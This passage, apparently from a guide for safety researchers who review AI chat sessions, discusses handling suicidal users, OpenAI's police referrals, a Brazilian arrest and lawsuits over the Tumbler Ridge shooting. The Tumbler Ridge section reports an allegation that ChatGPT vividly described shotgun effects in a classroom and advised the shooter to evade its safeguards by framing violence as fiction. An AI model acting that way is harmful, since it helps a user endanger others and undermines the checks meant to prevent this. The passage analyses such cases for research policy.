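A user who seems suicidal needs a faster and more careful response. Safety researchers usually have no training for this and can't see or question the person, so they should pass the session straight to colleagues who handle such cases. Those colleagues might send details of a crisis line or contact someone the user has named for this purpose. Calling the police is a last resort, since armed officers can frighten a person in crisis or make things worse.

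### Reporting planned violence

Doctors may break confidentiality when a patient poses an imminent danger to others, although even this exception is controversial. OpenAI has a similar rule for ChatGPT. Software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A conversation can meet this standard even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time.

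Few people who write about violence intend to commit it. Suppose 10,000 users write about killing someone and ten of them mean it. If reviewers recognise nine of these ten but wrongly report 2% of the other 9,990, the police will receive nine correct reports and about 200 false ones. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI hasn't published how many of its referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations they came from. The company has promised safety reports every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including these figures.

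One referral shows what is at stake for both safety and privacy. OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had written to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son, and the FBI told Brazil's justice ministry. Police arrested him on 19 June 2026, a day before they believed he planned to act. In a BBC report carried by InternetUA, *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a police chief said everything the company had reported turned out to be true. The man denies that he meant to harm his son. After 54 days, a court released him with an electronic tag, and by September prosecutors had not charged him.

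*Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026), from the BBC's Brazilian service, describes a man who was arrested after telling ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his son. Reporting him may have saved the child's life, or it may have put an innocent man in custody for almost two months. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Experts interviewed for the article also stress the need to examine whole conversations. A reply can show that the model was encouraging someone or that both were writing a story. A company that reports a user should therefore include the surrounding exchange, even though this reveals more about the user.

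### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a shooter killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In September, the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that the company flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has tested the allegations or ever applied such a duty to warn to an AI company.

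Other lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles its political relations, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this, as Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Whether or not the claim is true, it shows why staff who worry about a company's image shouldn't decide how to respond to a threat.

The case also shows how closely a model's fault can be connected to a danger from its user. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) summarises a Mother Jones article that doesn't describe its sources. The article alleges that ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If this is accurate, a researcher looking only for misaligned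 behaviour in the model could have come across a user who went on to kill people.

*OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) presents the dispute as a conflict between reporting threats and protecting users' confidentiality. How the courts resolve it could also affect safety research. A company liable only for threats its staff have seen has a reason to let them see less, while one liable for every threat it could have found has a reason to scan everyone and report people on weak evidence. Both incentives would be weaker if companies had to report serious threats that trained reviewers judge credible and, as a separate duty, look for dangerous faults in their models.

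### Planning for what reviewers may find

A research team should decide how to handle such findings before it opens any sessions. Its plan should name the colleagues who will handle an emergency and set the threshold for calling them. The plan should also forbid researchers from searching for wrongdoing by users or reporting minor offences. If the nurse had mentioned that she once took medicine from the ward, a study of the model's honesty would not justify telling the hospital or the police.

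If the company de-identifies a session by permanently separating it from its account, researchers who read a credible threat may have no way to find the person who wrote it. A separate team could keep the key that links sessions to accounts for a few weeks and use it only in an emergency. This would weaken users' privacy slightly and help only with recent sessions. Many research samples are months old. The danger has often passed by then, but the Tumbler Ridge shooting came about eight months after the alleged flag.
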